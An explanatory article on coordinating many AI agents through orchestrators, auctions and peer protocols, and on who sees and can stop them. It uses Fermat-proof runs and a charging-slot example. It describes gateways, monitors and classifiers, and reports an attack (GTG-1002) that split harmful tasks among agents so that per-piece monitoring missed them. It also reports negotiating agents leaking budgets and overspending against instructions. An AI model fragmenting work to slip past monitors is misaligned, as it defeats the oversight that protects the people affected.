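# Central and decentralized coordination of many AI agents, and the surveillance each makes possible

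## The coordination problem and three ways of solving it

Multi-agent coordination is the task of getting many AI agents to divide work or share a scarce resource without duplicating or undoing one another's efforts. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools: it plans a step, acts (for example, by running code or sending a message), reads the result and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this loop to distinguish an agent from a mere prompt. Usage elsewhere is looser. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent. The narrower sense is the one that matters for coordination, because a program that reacts to results can also react to other agents.

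An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A fleet is a large number of agents working at the same time in one system or shared environment. The agents may all be copies of a single design, each with its own instructions and record of what has happened so far. They can affect one another without communicating, for example by editing the same file.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group with about 10,000 agents working at once that settled the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Most businesses are far from coordinating agents on this scale. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers,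 online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found few that connected agents on purpose. Agents serving different employees met mainly by accident, in shared calendars, documents and code.

Some fleets need little coordination. If each agent searches a different program for security flaws, one agent's failure does no harm to the rest. Problems arise quickly when agents depend on the same things, as several experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show. In one, 30 agents began building a game together at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic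 attributes such problems to the tendency of agents built on the same model to make the same choice in similar situations, where people would make different ones.

A much smaller case contains most of the difficulty. Four households, A, B, C and D, share a building with two car-charging slots free tonight, and each has an agent trying to obtain one. A slot is worth 9 euros to A, 7 to B, 4 to C and 2 to D. The slots can be allocated in six ways. The best gives them to A and B, for a total value of 16 euros, and the worst gives them to C and D, for 6. Drawing lots would yield 11 on average. Anyone who had all four values could easily find the best allocation, but at the start nobody does. Each agent has only its own household's value, and as long as asking costs nothing, each household gains by reporting a higher one.

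### Orchestrators, markets and peers

One solution is to put an orchestrator in charge. This is a program or agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In the design that Weber describes, the orchestrator writes the workers' prompts, and the workers can then run in parallel. For the charging slots, an orchestrator would collect the four figures and pick two households. The advantage is a single consistent plan. However, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that the orchestrator can become a bottleneck as the fleet grows, and that everything stops if it fails.

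A market mechanism is a rule that turns bids or offers into an allocation and payments. The agents bid for the slots, and the rule determines who gets them and what the winners pay. No planner has to understand anyone's needs, but someone still has to run the auction. Automated bidders already bid this way for advertising space, in auctions that finish within milliseconds, but Reid and colleagues note that these bidders are not yet language-model agents.

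Agents can also coordinate directly through a peer protocol, a set of rules that puts none of them in charge. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this kind called AgentNet. The agent holding a request can do the work, split it into smaller pieces or forward it to another agent. It chooses based on its own abilities, what it has recorded about its neighbours and how earlier requests turned out. Other peer designs rely on voting, or on a shared "blackboard" where agents post what they have done and what remains.

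Weber lists auctions among the peer methods too, and agents could hold one without a host. But most markets have a host, and the host's power is a reason to treat markets separately. Weber also reports that centrally controlled designs dominated in practice in 2025. This finding is based on published case studies from a single software platform, which are better evidence of what developers build first than of what works best.

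Many real systems mix these methods. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a range from one leader directing all the agents to no fixed leader. Peng and colleagues express the range as a number *d* between 0 and 1. At *d* = 0 a central controller handles the whole request, and at *d* = 1 the AgentNet peers do. In between, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each piece to the peers with probability *q*, and otherwise to the central controller. Up to *d* = 0.5, the pieces are small and *q* = 2*d*. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger, which leaves the receiving agents more to decide, and *q* = 2*d* − 1, so it starts again from near zero.

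At the midpoint of this dial, *d* = 0.5, the probability is 1, so every piece goes to the peers, who decide how to do it. The coordinator still divides the work, releases each piece when the earlier ones are finished, and records every result, so it has an overview of everything. Whether this system is decentralized depends on whether the word refers to who decides how the work is done or who has an overview of it.

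### Who decides, who sees and who can stop the agents

Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) argue in *Defining Decentralization* that "decentralization" has no meaning until the speaker names a dimension, such as ownership or authority. Their main illustration is federated learning, a way of training a model on data held on many devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends only an update to a server, which merges the updates. Machine-learning researchers often call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices. The engineer Paul Baran's classic scheme sorts communication networks into centralized, decentralized and distributed ones. Federated learning is centralized under that scheme because every device depends on one server. Both descriptions are correct, since the first refers to where the data are held and the second to how the devices are connected.

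Three such questions matter most for fleets of agents: who decides what the agents do, who sees their messages and actions, and who can stop them by switching them off, withdrawing their permissions or cutting their connections. The answers often differ within a single system. Martin reports that in Anthropic's proof project, the agents could claim tasks for themselves through a shared database, while all their traffic passed through one gateway and a monitor reviewed every action. OpenAI's agents worked out the mathematics as peers, exchanging messages within their groups. Its staff chose which version of the problem each group attacked, moved agents over from other problems when Navier–Stokes looked promising, and carried useful findings between groups. The company also monitored the agents throughout and could have shut the work down.

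A party may also be able to stop agents without seeing what they do, or the reverse. A hosting company can cut the power to machines whose encrypted traffic it cannot read. A member of the public who reads an open noticeboard for agents can see everything posted there but cannot stop any of it. The operator is whoever runs the infrastructure that coordination passes through, such as an orchestrator, marketplace, registry or gateway. It is important to identify the operator because it may have the best view of the work even if it makes no decisions about it.

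How good a view an observer gets depends partly on the shape of the network. If one of 1,000 agents is the hub and the others communicate only with it, the network is a star with 999 links. If every pair of agents can communicate directly, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 499,500 for 1,000 agents. (Qi and colleagues, who define this fully connected case formally, count each direction separately, which would double the total.) Doubling the fleet to 2,000 agents roughly doubles the number of links in the star, to 1,999, but roughly quadruples the number in the full network, to 1,999,000.

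In the star, the hub handles every message, so its visibility (the share of traffic it can observe) is 100 per cent. In the full network, each agent is party to 999 of the 499,500 links, or one in 500. Removing the star's hub leaves the other 999 agents unable to communicate, while removing any one agent from the full network leaves 498,501 links in place.

These counts show which agents can talk to each other, but they can mislead about who can listen. All 499,500 conversations may run through one company's servers, and unless the agents encrypt their messages, that company can read every one. A shared blackboard looks centralized because every agent connects to it, which puts its host at the centre of a star, but it gives no orders. Agents also don't use all the links they have. Ten thousand agents form 49,995,000 pairs. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes,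 so if each message had a single recipient, fewer than one pair in eighteen can have exchanged a message.

Delay makes it harder to stop agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents across many machines, compares central and federated control. Central control makes it simpler to apply one policy and audit the results, but it concentrates power and creates a single point whose failure affects everyone. A federation, in which several authorities each govern their own part, preserves local control, but local copies of the rules go out of date, and an order withdrawing an agent's permissions takes time to arrive everywhere. The design would let local authorities handle low-risk decisions using their stored copies, but would require them to consult a higher authority when the stakes are high or the case is unclear.

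### One organisation, several, or none

All of this gets harder when the agents belong to different owners. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote a framework for the Australian government that sorts deployments into three tiers. The minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents determines the tier.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets its permissions and can switch it off. The Australian telecoms company Telstra, for example, has run a trial in which agents detect a network outage and move important applications to working hardware. The organisation may still not understand what its agents are doing, because they can act faster than human reviewers can follow.

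Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. They may write the rules together, or a mediating party may set them, as Amazon does for the retailers whose automated systems adjust prices on its marketplace. International aviation works on the same principle. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and is routine because both follow a shared framework. Each organisation can watch and stop its own agents but not the others'. They may therefore all miss a harmful pattern that spans several organisations, unless the shared infrastructure pools enough information to reveal it.

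No central body governs an open environment. When an agent deals with another party, it may be unclear whose agent that party is, or whether it is an agent at all. People already use OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, to check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web, which has no register of acceptable counterparties. Participants can adopt common standards voluntarily, and Reid and colleagues discuss how far such arrangements might go. But nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or order them all to shut down.

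A system's tier depends on where an organisation deploys it, not on how capable its agents are. The tier can also change without the organisation noticing. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers no longer governs the whole system once a customer sends an agent instead.

The tiers are independent of the choice between orchestrator, market and peers. OpenAI's agents worked as peers under singular governance, whereas a marketplace used by a hundred companies can have a single operator in the middle. The four households could be in any tier. If the building's manager supplies all four agents, one organisation governs them. If each household brings its own agent and accepts the building's terms, governance is federated. If the agents look for a charger anywhere in the city and bargain with whoever answers, they are in the open tier.

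### Watching agents and watching people

Anthropic's monitor reviewed everything that 1,000 agents did without seeing anyone's private life, because the agents were doing mathematics in sealed-off machines. The charging agents' bids, however, can reveal a household's private life. Suppose the building's system records that household A's agent offered 9 euros for tonight, when on most nights it offers 2. This entry helps someone checking the agents to establish whether that agent bid once, kept to the rules and paid. But someone curious about the household could also take it as a sign of a long drive tomorrow, or take a week with no bids as a sign that the flat is empty.

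Metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and how much, would show the empty week just as well as the content of the bids. An agent identifier is a lasting label or credential that ties actions to one agent and, often, to its principal. It makes it possible to join scattered records into a continuous history, and it also lets an investigator find the agent that flooded a queue with requests.

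Telling agents to keep information private only partly protects it. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents told to withhold private information routinely revealed it while being helpful, for instance by sharing when a third person was free or by explaining a refusal in a way that exposed a prior commitment. Leaks also accumulate, since a counterpart can learn from what an agent concedes and what it declines. A filter that checks messages one at a time will miss much of this.

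In principle, the two kinds of surveillance need different information. To check that no agent bids twice, the building's system must be able to tell the four agents apart, but it doesn't need to know which flat each one serves. The two kinds are hard to keep separate when something goes wrong and somebody has to pay for the damage. An agent cannot be held liable, so the inquiry has to identify the principal, and records that can't be traced to a household are of little use in doing so.

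## How a central orchestrator runs a fleet

An orchestrator receives a goal, splits it into tasks, assigns the tasks to agents, collects the results and checks them. If a result is missing or wrong, it revises the plan and tries again. It stops when it has met the goal or run out of time or money. The orchestrator may be an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, a language-model agent that writes its own plan, or a mixture of the two.

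### Four cars and one orchestrator

Suppose the manager of the building with two charging slots installs an orchestrator and tells it to assign tonight's slots where they are worth most. At this point the orchestrator has only the goal, the number of slots, the deadline and the list of eligible households.

The orchestrator then splits the job into tasks. Four tasks each involve asking one household's agent what a slot is worth, and these can run at the same time. Choosing the winners has to wait for all four answers, and switching on the chargers has to wait for the choice. A plan like this, with an arrow from each task to every task that needs its result, is called a task graph. The arrows must not form a loop, because each task in the loop would be waiting for another and none could start.

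The orchestrator assigns the tasks by sending each agent an instruction, and it records which agent has which task and when the answer is due. The instructions can be short. C's agent, for example, has to know what to report and in what form, but nothing about A, B or D.

The answers reveal much more. A's agent reports 9 euros and explains that A is driving to a hospital in another city at dawn. B's agent reports 7 because B works a late shift tomorrow. C's reports 4 because the battery is half full, and D's reports 2 because D is away until Sunday. The orchestrator could choose between the answers using the numbers alone, but a bare number is easy to inflate, so it collects more private data to check them. It asks for reasons, and if it doubts one, it can ask for a battery reading or a calendar entry.

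The orchestrator gives the slots to A and B. To decide this, it collected four valuations and information about a medical matter, a work schedule and which flat will be empty this weekend. C and D disclosed as much as A and B but received no slots.

The orchestrator also has a good reason to keep what it has learned. If B's car hasn't arrived by ten o'clock, the orchestrator can revise the plan and give the slot to C at once, because it still has C's figure. When both cars have finished charging, it can stop. It then hardly needs the records unless somebody disputes the result, but nothing in the cycle deletes them.

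### Task graphs

For a larger goal, the shape of the graph limits how much a larger fleet can help. Let *W* be the total work in agent-hours, *S* the length in hours of the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and *p* the number of agents. The job takes at least *W*/*p* hours or *S* hours, whichever is larger. If a job has 10,000 agent-hours of work and its longest chain is 20 hours, 100 agents need at least 100 hours and 500 agents need at least 20. Adding more agents cannot lower that minimum, because the chain still takes 20 hours.

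One way to shorten the chain is to fix in advance exactly what each task must deliver. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this for mathematics. People and agents use it to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The paper's main example is a theorem Hao Huang proved in 2019 about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes. The theorem rests on three lemmas (smaller results) and a short fact that connects them. In an ordinary task graph, the agent proving the theorem would wait for all four.

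On Prove2Me, an agent can submit a "proof-sketch" of a theorem before its lemmas are proved. The sketch derives the theorem from the lemmas, taking them as given. Lean checks that the derivation is sound, and each unproved lemma becomes an open task for any agent. When the last one is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved too. This works because nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so the agent that proves a lemma and the agent that relies on it are using the same statement.

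The risk is that agents will build on a false statement. Chen and colleagues report that, in the same project, one agent based a proof sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and this version completed that branch of the proof. The agents revised the plan without an orchestrator telling them to.

*AutoformBot* (2026) takes a more conventional approach, using software to track which tasks depend on which and schedule thousands of agents accordingly. The system turned 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions and theorems.

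### The September proof

Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, depended heavily on a good task graph. Dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days in August. Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where Prove2Me originated, adds that the agents also duplicated work. Only about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts.

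The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, which kept the state of the project in a shared graph. An agent that had forgotten the plan, or had never known it, could look up which statements were still open and ready to work on. The final proof used about 29,500 theorems. Even at 50 words each, their statements would total almost 1.5 million words, far more than any agent needs to read to choose its next task.

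Humans gave the agents little direction. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group designed the platform, occasionally set priorities with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's statements and proved them.

The day-by-day record in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is most informative about checking and revising. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but an agent can still waste days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it began. This caught several false statements early, though the reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent reasoned through a case and approved a false lemma, but another agent computed the same case and found a counterexample before anyone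 tried to prove the lemma.

The agents were much worse at predicting how long tasks would take. One lemma was labeled "days" until an agent noticed that its proof needed a result the project had rated at months. Another step, rated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because the agent that received it had already written most of the hard part for another purpose. An orchestrator that assigned agents strictly by these estimates would have given many of them the wrong tasks.

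Deciding when to stop also took care. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, the last open statement was proved, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But Prove2Me checks statements one at a time, so two theorems that relied on each other could both pass without either having been proved. The team therefore recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and planned to check the whole graph for loops. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, also compiled the code and confirmed the result. Xena's *FLT* (2026), his blog post on the proof, reports that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

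### One lead and 999 helpers

Two months later, Anthropic tried again without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. Martin describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The team's prompt listed 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. The agents also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the September proof. The staff told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it when a task was unclear. They gave no other advice on how to organise.

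Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, on its own small virtual machine. The sandbox had a command line, a file editor and a copy of Lean, but no internet access. Anthropic had first put all the agents on one shared machine, but with about 100 agents, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Separate machines solved that problem but left the agents with no shared place to work, so Anthropic gave them two. One was a code repository, in which each agent developed its proofs on its own branch and then asked to merge them into the main version, where a grader checked them. The other was the database in which they claimed tasks, an ordinary one that also held their notes and a log of finished work. If two agents try to claim the same task at once, the database can process the requests one after the other,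 so the second agent finds the task taken and looks for another without the lead having to intervene.

The gateway carried the agents' requests to the database and the repository, as well as their calls to the language model, without which an agent cannot take another step. The monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, also examined every command and file edit before it ran, early enough to prevent harm.

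The two runs differed in many ways besides the number of agents:

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Text generated by the agents | About 6 billion tokens (word fragments) | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | Just under 2 million lines |
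| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | General-purpose database and code repository |
| Steering during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | Automatic reminders of the time left |
| Mathematical starting point | The goal theorem and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |

The second team had a better model and a considerable head start, so the comparison can't show how much of the speed came from having more agents or from how they were organised. The November run also probably used more agent time. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours amount to 28,700 agent-hours, and the September team would have needed 109 agents around the clock to match that.

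The November run shows that a complete view of a fleet need not come from directing it. The lead was nominally in charge, but it knew only what it read in the database or heard from helpers. Anthropic could have removed the lead and let the agents organise themselves through the shared records without losing any visibility, because that came from sealing the sandboxes and leaving the gateway as the only way out.

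### Where the centre gives way

The early Fermat attempts failed because of limited memory, a problem that a shared record largely solves. Queues are harder to avoid. Suppose an orchestrator needs 30 seconds to read a result and write the next instruction, and a worker needs two hours for each task. The orchestrator can then keep about 240 workers busy. If it has 1,000, most of them will be waiting for instructions. In general, the limit is the time a task takes divided by the time the orchestrator spends on it. Letting agents claim tasks from a database raises this limit considerably, because the orchestrator no longer has to handle every handover.

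Queues also form where results are combined. In many Lean projects, a change to one file means rechecking every file that depends on it, so large teams of agents pass their changes through a single merge queue. Chen and colleagues report that this queue became the bottleneck in earlier projects with thousands of agents. Prove2Me reduces the problem by keeping each statement and its proof in separate files that compile independently.

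A central component can also fail outright. If an orchestrator keeps the plan only in its own memory and crashes, its workers can finish their current tasks, but the rest of the plan is lost. If the plan is in a database, a replacement orchestrator can read it and continue. The fleet then depends on the database, as Anthropic's 100-agent runs depended on their shared machine. In the November design, a gateway failure would have halted all 1,000 agents. This dependence is partly an advantage for safety, because the same component gives staff one place to cut the agents off.

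A lead may also fail by making a bad plan. The lead in the November run received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Martin gives no reason for them, but a lead that stops early or neglects part of the problem can waste the time of hundreds of helpers.

Workers who see only their own tasks cause another kind of problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list two relevant ways a fleet can fail even when one organisation controls every agent. Information may get lost or misread as it passes between agents, and agents may make wrong assumptions about what the others know. A wider view helped on the fifth day of the September run, when an agent working on one statement realised that it didn't need a difficult result it had been trying to establish, because a known argument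 led directly to the goal. A worker told to prove that result without knowing its purpose would have kept trying to prove it.

A narrow view can protect privacy, since B's agent shouldn't know why A is going to a hospital. But it also makes it easier for a malicious orchestrator to hide the purpose of the work from the agents doing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses GTG-1002, a hacking operation that used Anthropic's models. The attackers deliberately divided harmful tasks among agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them. Both the workers and a monitor that judges each piece separately can miss a harm that is visible only in the whole plan.

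### Layers of orchestrators

The usual remedy for an overloaded central orchestrator is to add layers. The top orchestrator directs a few others, each of which directs a few more, down to the workers. If every orchestrator has ten subordinates, three layers can direct 1,000 workers, with one orchestrator at the top, ten in the middle and 100 at the bottom. If each task takes two hours, an orchestrator at the bottom receives a result every 12 minutes on average, which is easy to keep up with.

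This hierarchy requires 111 agents that do none of the work themselves, and it loses a good deal of detail. If each manager condenses ten reports into one the length of a single report, the top orchestrator reads ten reports covering the work of 1,000 agents, and 99 per cent of the original text is gone. The summaries may well leave out a discovery in one branch that matters only in another. Instructions can also lose detail on the way down, and an order to stop has to pass through every layer unless the operator can cut the agents off directly.

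Layers help most when the work divides into largely independent parts. In this example, each worker has 999 colleagues. Nine share its immediate manager and another 90 are in the same tenth of the fleet, but it can reach the other 900 only through the top orchestrator. If any two workers were equally likely to need each other's results, about 90 per cent of exchanges would pass through the top, with each message crossing six links. The designer therefore has to group tasks so that most dependencies stay within a branch, which is difficult to do in advance when, as in the Fermat project, agents are still discovering what depends on what.

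Failures become more local. Losing a bottom manager strands ten workers and losing a middle manager strands 100, while the rest can continue with their current tasks. But there are also more managers that can fail or misunderstand their orders.

Layers also change what information about people reaches the centre. If a city ran car charging through one orchestrator per building, each orchestrator could send the city only the amount of power its building needed that night, without the households' reasons, so the city would not learn about A's trip to the hospital. The building's orchestrator would still have all the information about its four households, and if a single company ran all the orchestrators on its own servers, that company could still read all of it.

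## How markets and auctions allocate work among agents

An orchestrator can plan only with the information it receives. The building's orchestrator needed to know about a hospital trip and a late shift before it could assign two charging slots. A market requires less information to be shared, because each household's agent uses everything it knows to work out what a slot is worth and then sends only one number.

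### Hayek and the planners

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for arrangements of this kind in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge that an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A central board would have to collect this knowledge as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and so lose the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which prices convey. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

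Hayek was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts that Lange and Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently, partly by setting prices. Lange's board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus. In his last essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange argued that computers could now solve the planners' equations faster than a market could.

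Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI strengthens the case for central planning, because it can turn local know-how into data and process far more data than a human manager can. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Let *λ* be the factor by which directing both cafés together raises the return on a manager's effort. Let *α* be the return a manager could get alone, as a share of the return with headquarters' help. Headquarters is certain to be the better owner if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. When *α* is 0.2, for example, joint direction has to raise returns by more than 60 per cent.

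The answer changes if the manager can't pass on their knowledge of local tastes. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the ovens, and a manager who doesn't own them has less reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. AI that extracts the same knowledge from sales records gives headquarters a reason to own the ovens again.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, reprinted by Addis Fortune (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu set out the opposite answer. On this reading of Hayek, markets create information as people adapt to change, so even an all-powerful language model could not handle that information centrally. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for both decentralized and central coordination. Dispersed knowledge and the cost of large models favour many cheap specialist agents, but agents exchange messages so quickly that one coordinator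 could deal with every participant directly.

Easy communication weakens Hayek's point about getting knowledge to the centre, but it does much less to ensure honesty, which is the difficulty in the charging example. The four households' values would fit in one text message, but each household gains by exaggerating. If one company owns all the agents, it can largely avoid this problem by instructing them to report accurately. Agents with different owners need a reason to be honest, such as a payment.

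### Announce, bid, award, report

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of bidding long before language models existed. In 1980 Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, in which a program with a task to assign acts as the manager. The manager announces the task, who is eligible and when bidding closes. Programs that could do the work reply with bids describing what they offer. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor, does the work and reports the result. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

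Suppose a managing agent needs a program tested. One bidder is free now and needs 40 minutes. Another is busy for the next 20 minutes but has already written most of the test, so it needs only ten minutes after that. The manager chooses the second bidder, which will finish ten minutes sooner. An orchestrator assigning work from a list of idle agents would have overlooked that bidder because it was busy. Bidding lets a manager find such matches deliberately. In the September Fermat project, a similar match happened by luck, on the step that took two hours instead of weeks.

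The drawback is extra messages. Announcing each of that project's 29,500 theorems to 1,000 agents would take 29.5 million messages before any agent had bid. Contract Net reduces the number by letting managers send announcements only to likely contractors.

Smith's programs were meant to cooperate, so their bids only needed to describe their abilities. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar cycle, modelled on online advertising auctions, for agents that work for payment. A user might ask for a business trip to Beijing costing at most 3,000 dollars. The exchange broadcasts the request to "hubs", each of which coordinates a team of agents, and scores the hubs' offers on price, quality, time and risk. It bases the winner's payment on the second-highest score. When there are too few bidders for real competition, it assigns the work directly at a standard price.

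A winning team then has to divide its earnings. Yang and colleagues suggest the Shapley value, which pays each agent the average amount it adds across every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose one agent could earn 2 euros alone, another could earn 4, and together they earn 10. The agent that could earn 2 alone adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so it gets 4. The other adds 4 or 8, so it gets 6.

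There is little evidence that the exchange would work. Yang and colleagues compared five allocation rules in 1,350 simulated trials, using ten agent profiles based on real software tools. The auction's average quality score was 0.934, against 0.929 for choosing agents at random and 0.938 or 0.939 for three simpler rules. The simulation also assumed that every agent reported its abilities honestly, which removes the main problem that an auction's payments are supposed to solve.

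### The charging slots at auction

The building's manager can solve that problem for the two slots with a sealed-bid auction. Each agent submits one bid without seeing the others. The two highest bidders win, and both pay the highest losing bid. If all four bid honestly, A bids 9 euros, B bids 7, C bids 4 and D bids 2. A and B win and pay 4 euros each.

Honesty is best for each household because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A household wins if its bid is among the top two, so it must beat the second-highest of the other three bids. If it wins, it pays the amount of that rival bid.

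| Household | Value of a slot | Bid it must beat, and would pay | Result of an honest bid | Result of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €9 | €4 | Wins | Gains €5 |
| B | €7 | €4 | Wins | Gains €3 |
| C | €4 | €7 | Loses | Would lose €3 |
| D | €2 | €7 | Loses | Would lose €5 |

A can't lower its price by bidding less than 9, and if it bids below 4 it loses a slot it wanted. C can win only by bidding more than 7, and would then pay 7 for something worth 4. Whatever the others bid, an honest bid wins when the price is below the household's value and loses when the price is above it.

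Under other payment rules, agents can gain by bidding below their true values. If winners paid their own bids, A would gain nothing by bidding its true value of 9 and would have to guess how low it could bid and still win. If each winner paid the next bid below its own, A would pay 7 and B would pay 4. A could then bid 5, still win, and pay only 4.

The proof assumes that each household wants one slot, knows what that slot is worth to it and treats tonight as separate from other nights. If the manager will use tonight's bids to set a minimum price tomorrow, A has a reason to bid below 9. Bidders can also defeat the rule by colluding to keep their bids low.

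The orchestrator had asked for reasons and battery readings because it couldn't trust the numbers alone. The auction doesn't need them, so nobody has to mention a hospital. But the manager still learns all four values and could exploit them. A fake bid of 6.99 euros would raise the price for both winners to 6.99, and the manager would collect 13.98 euros instead of 8.

A rising-price auction reveals less to the manager. The price starts at zero and climbs, and each agent stays in until the price reaches its household's value. D leaves at 2 euros and C at 4. Two agents remain for two slots, so the auction stops, and A and B pay 4 euros each. The allocation and payments are the same as before, but the manager doesn't learn A's and B's exact values, only that both are above 4 euros. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) likewise describes sealed-bid and open auctions as sharing an allocation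 rule but differing in information.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal proved a general version of this result in 2020, in their work on the auction that moved American television frequencies to mobile broadband. They call the property unconditional winner privacy, which means that winners reveal only enough about their values to show that they should win.

This makes the fake bidder riskier to use, because the manager could keep it in the auction past 4 euros but wouldn't know when to withdraw it. If the fake bidder is still there when B leaves at 7, the manager sells one slot for 7 euros, fails to sell the other, and earns less than the 8 euros it would have made by running the auction honestly.

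The losers get no such protection, since the manager learns C's and D's values exactly. A household that loses on most nights also leaves a long record of the prices at which it dropped out. Encrypted auctions can hide losing bids as well. Agents' speed makes the rising-price format practical. Raising the price to 4 euros in one-cent steps takes 400 steps, which would be tedious for people but takes agents very little time.

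### Bargaining between two agents

The charging auction works partly because the manager doesn't want the slots for itself. When buyer and seller both have private values, even the best rule can miss a trade that would benefit both. Suppose A no longer needs its slot much and values it at 3 euros, while a neighbour, E, has come home with an empty battery and values it at 7. Any price between 3 and 7 would leave both better off, but if A's agent insists on at least 6 and E's agent offers at most 4, there is no deal.

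Each side would do best to report honestly if its report did not affect its own price, as in the auction. E would pay the value A reported, 3 euros, and A would receive the value E reported, 7 euros. Someone else would have to pay the missing 4 euros.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade while both sides take part willingly, have reason to be honest and receive no outside money. In their standard example, with each side's value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 euros, the best unsubsidised rule allows a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 2.50 euros higher than the seller's. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades then fail, but most of these are small, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gain is lost. Smarter agents can't negotiate past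 this limit, because each side still has reason to hide its true value. The loss does become small in a market with many buyers and sellers.

Within that limit, the stronger negotiator gets the better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent below wholesale to 20 per cent above retail. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

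Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal agents by comparing prices in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Compared with a baseline in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers and received 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers. The mean baseline payment was 1.4 million dollars, so expensive property dominates these averages. The percentages are changes in price, so the sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage.

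Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, despite instructions not to. The sellers then moved their offers towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with more to spend also generally bargained less hard. A small version of Qwen2.5 exceeded its budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the nine models, while several others did so in 1 to 3 per cent. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a gap between expensive and cheap agents could persist as both improve.

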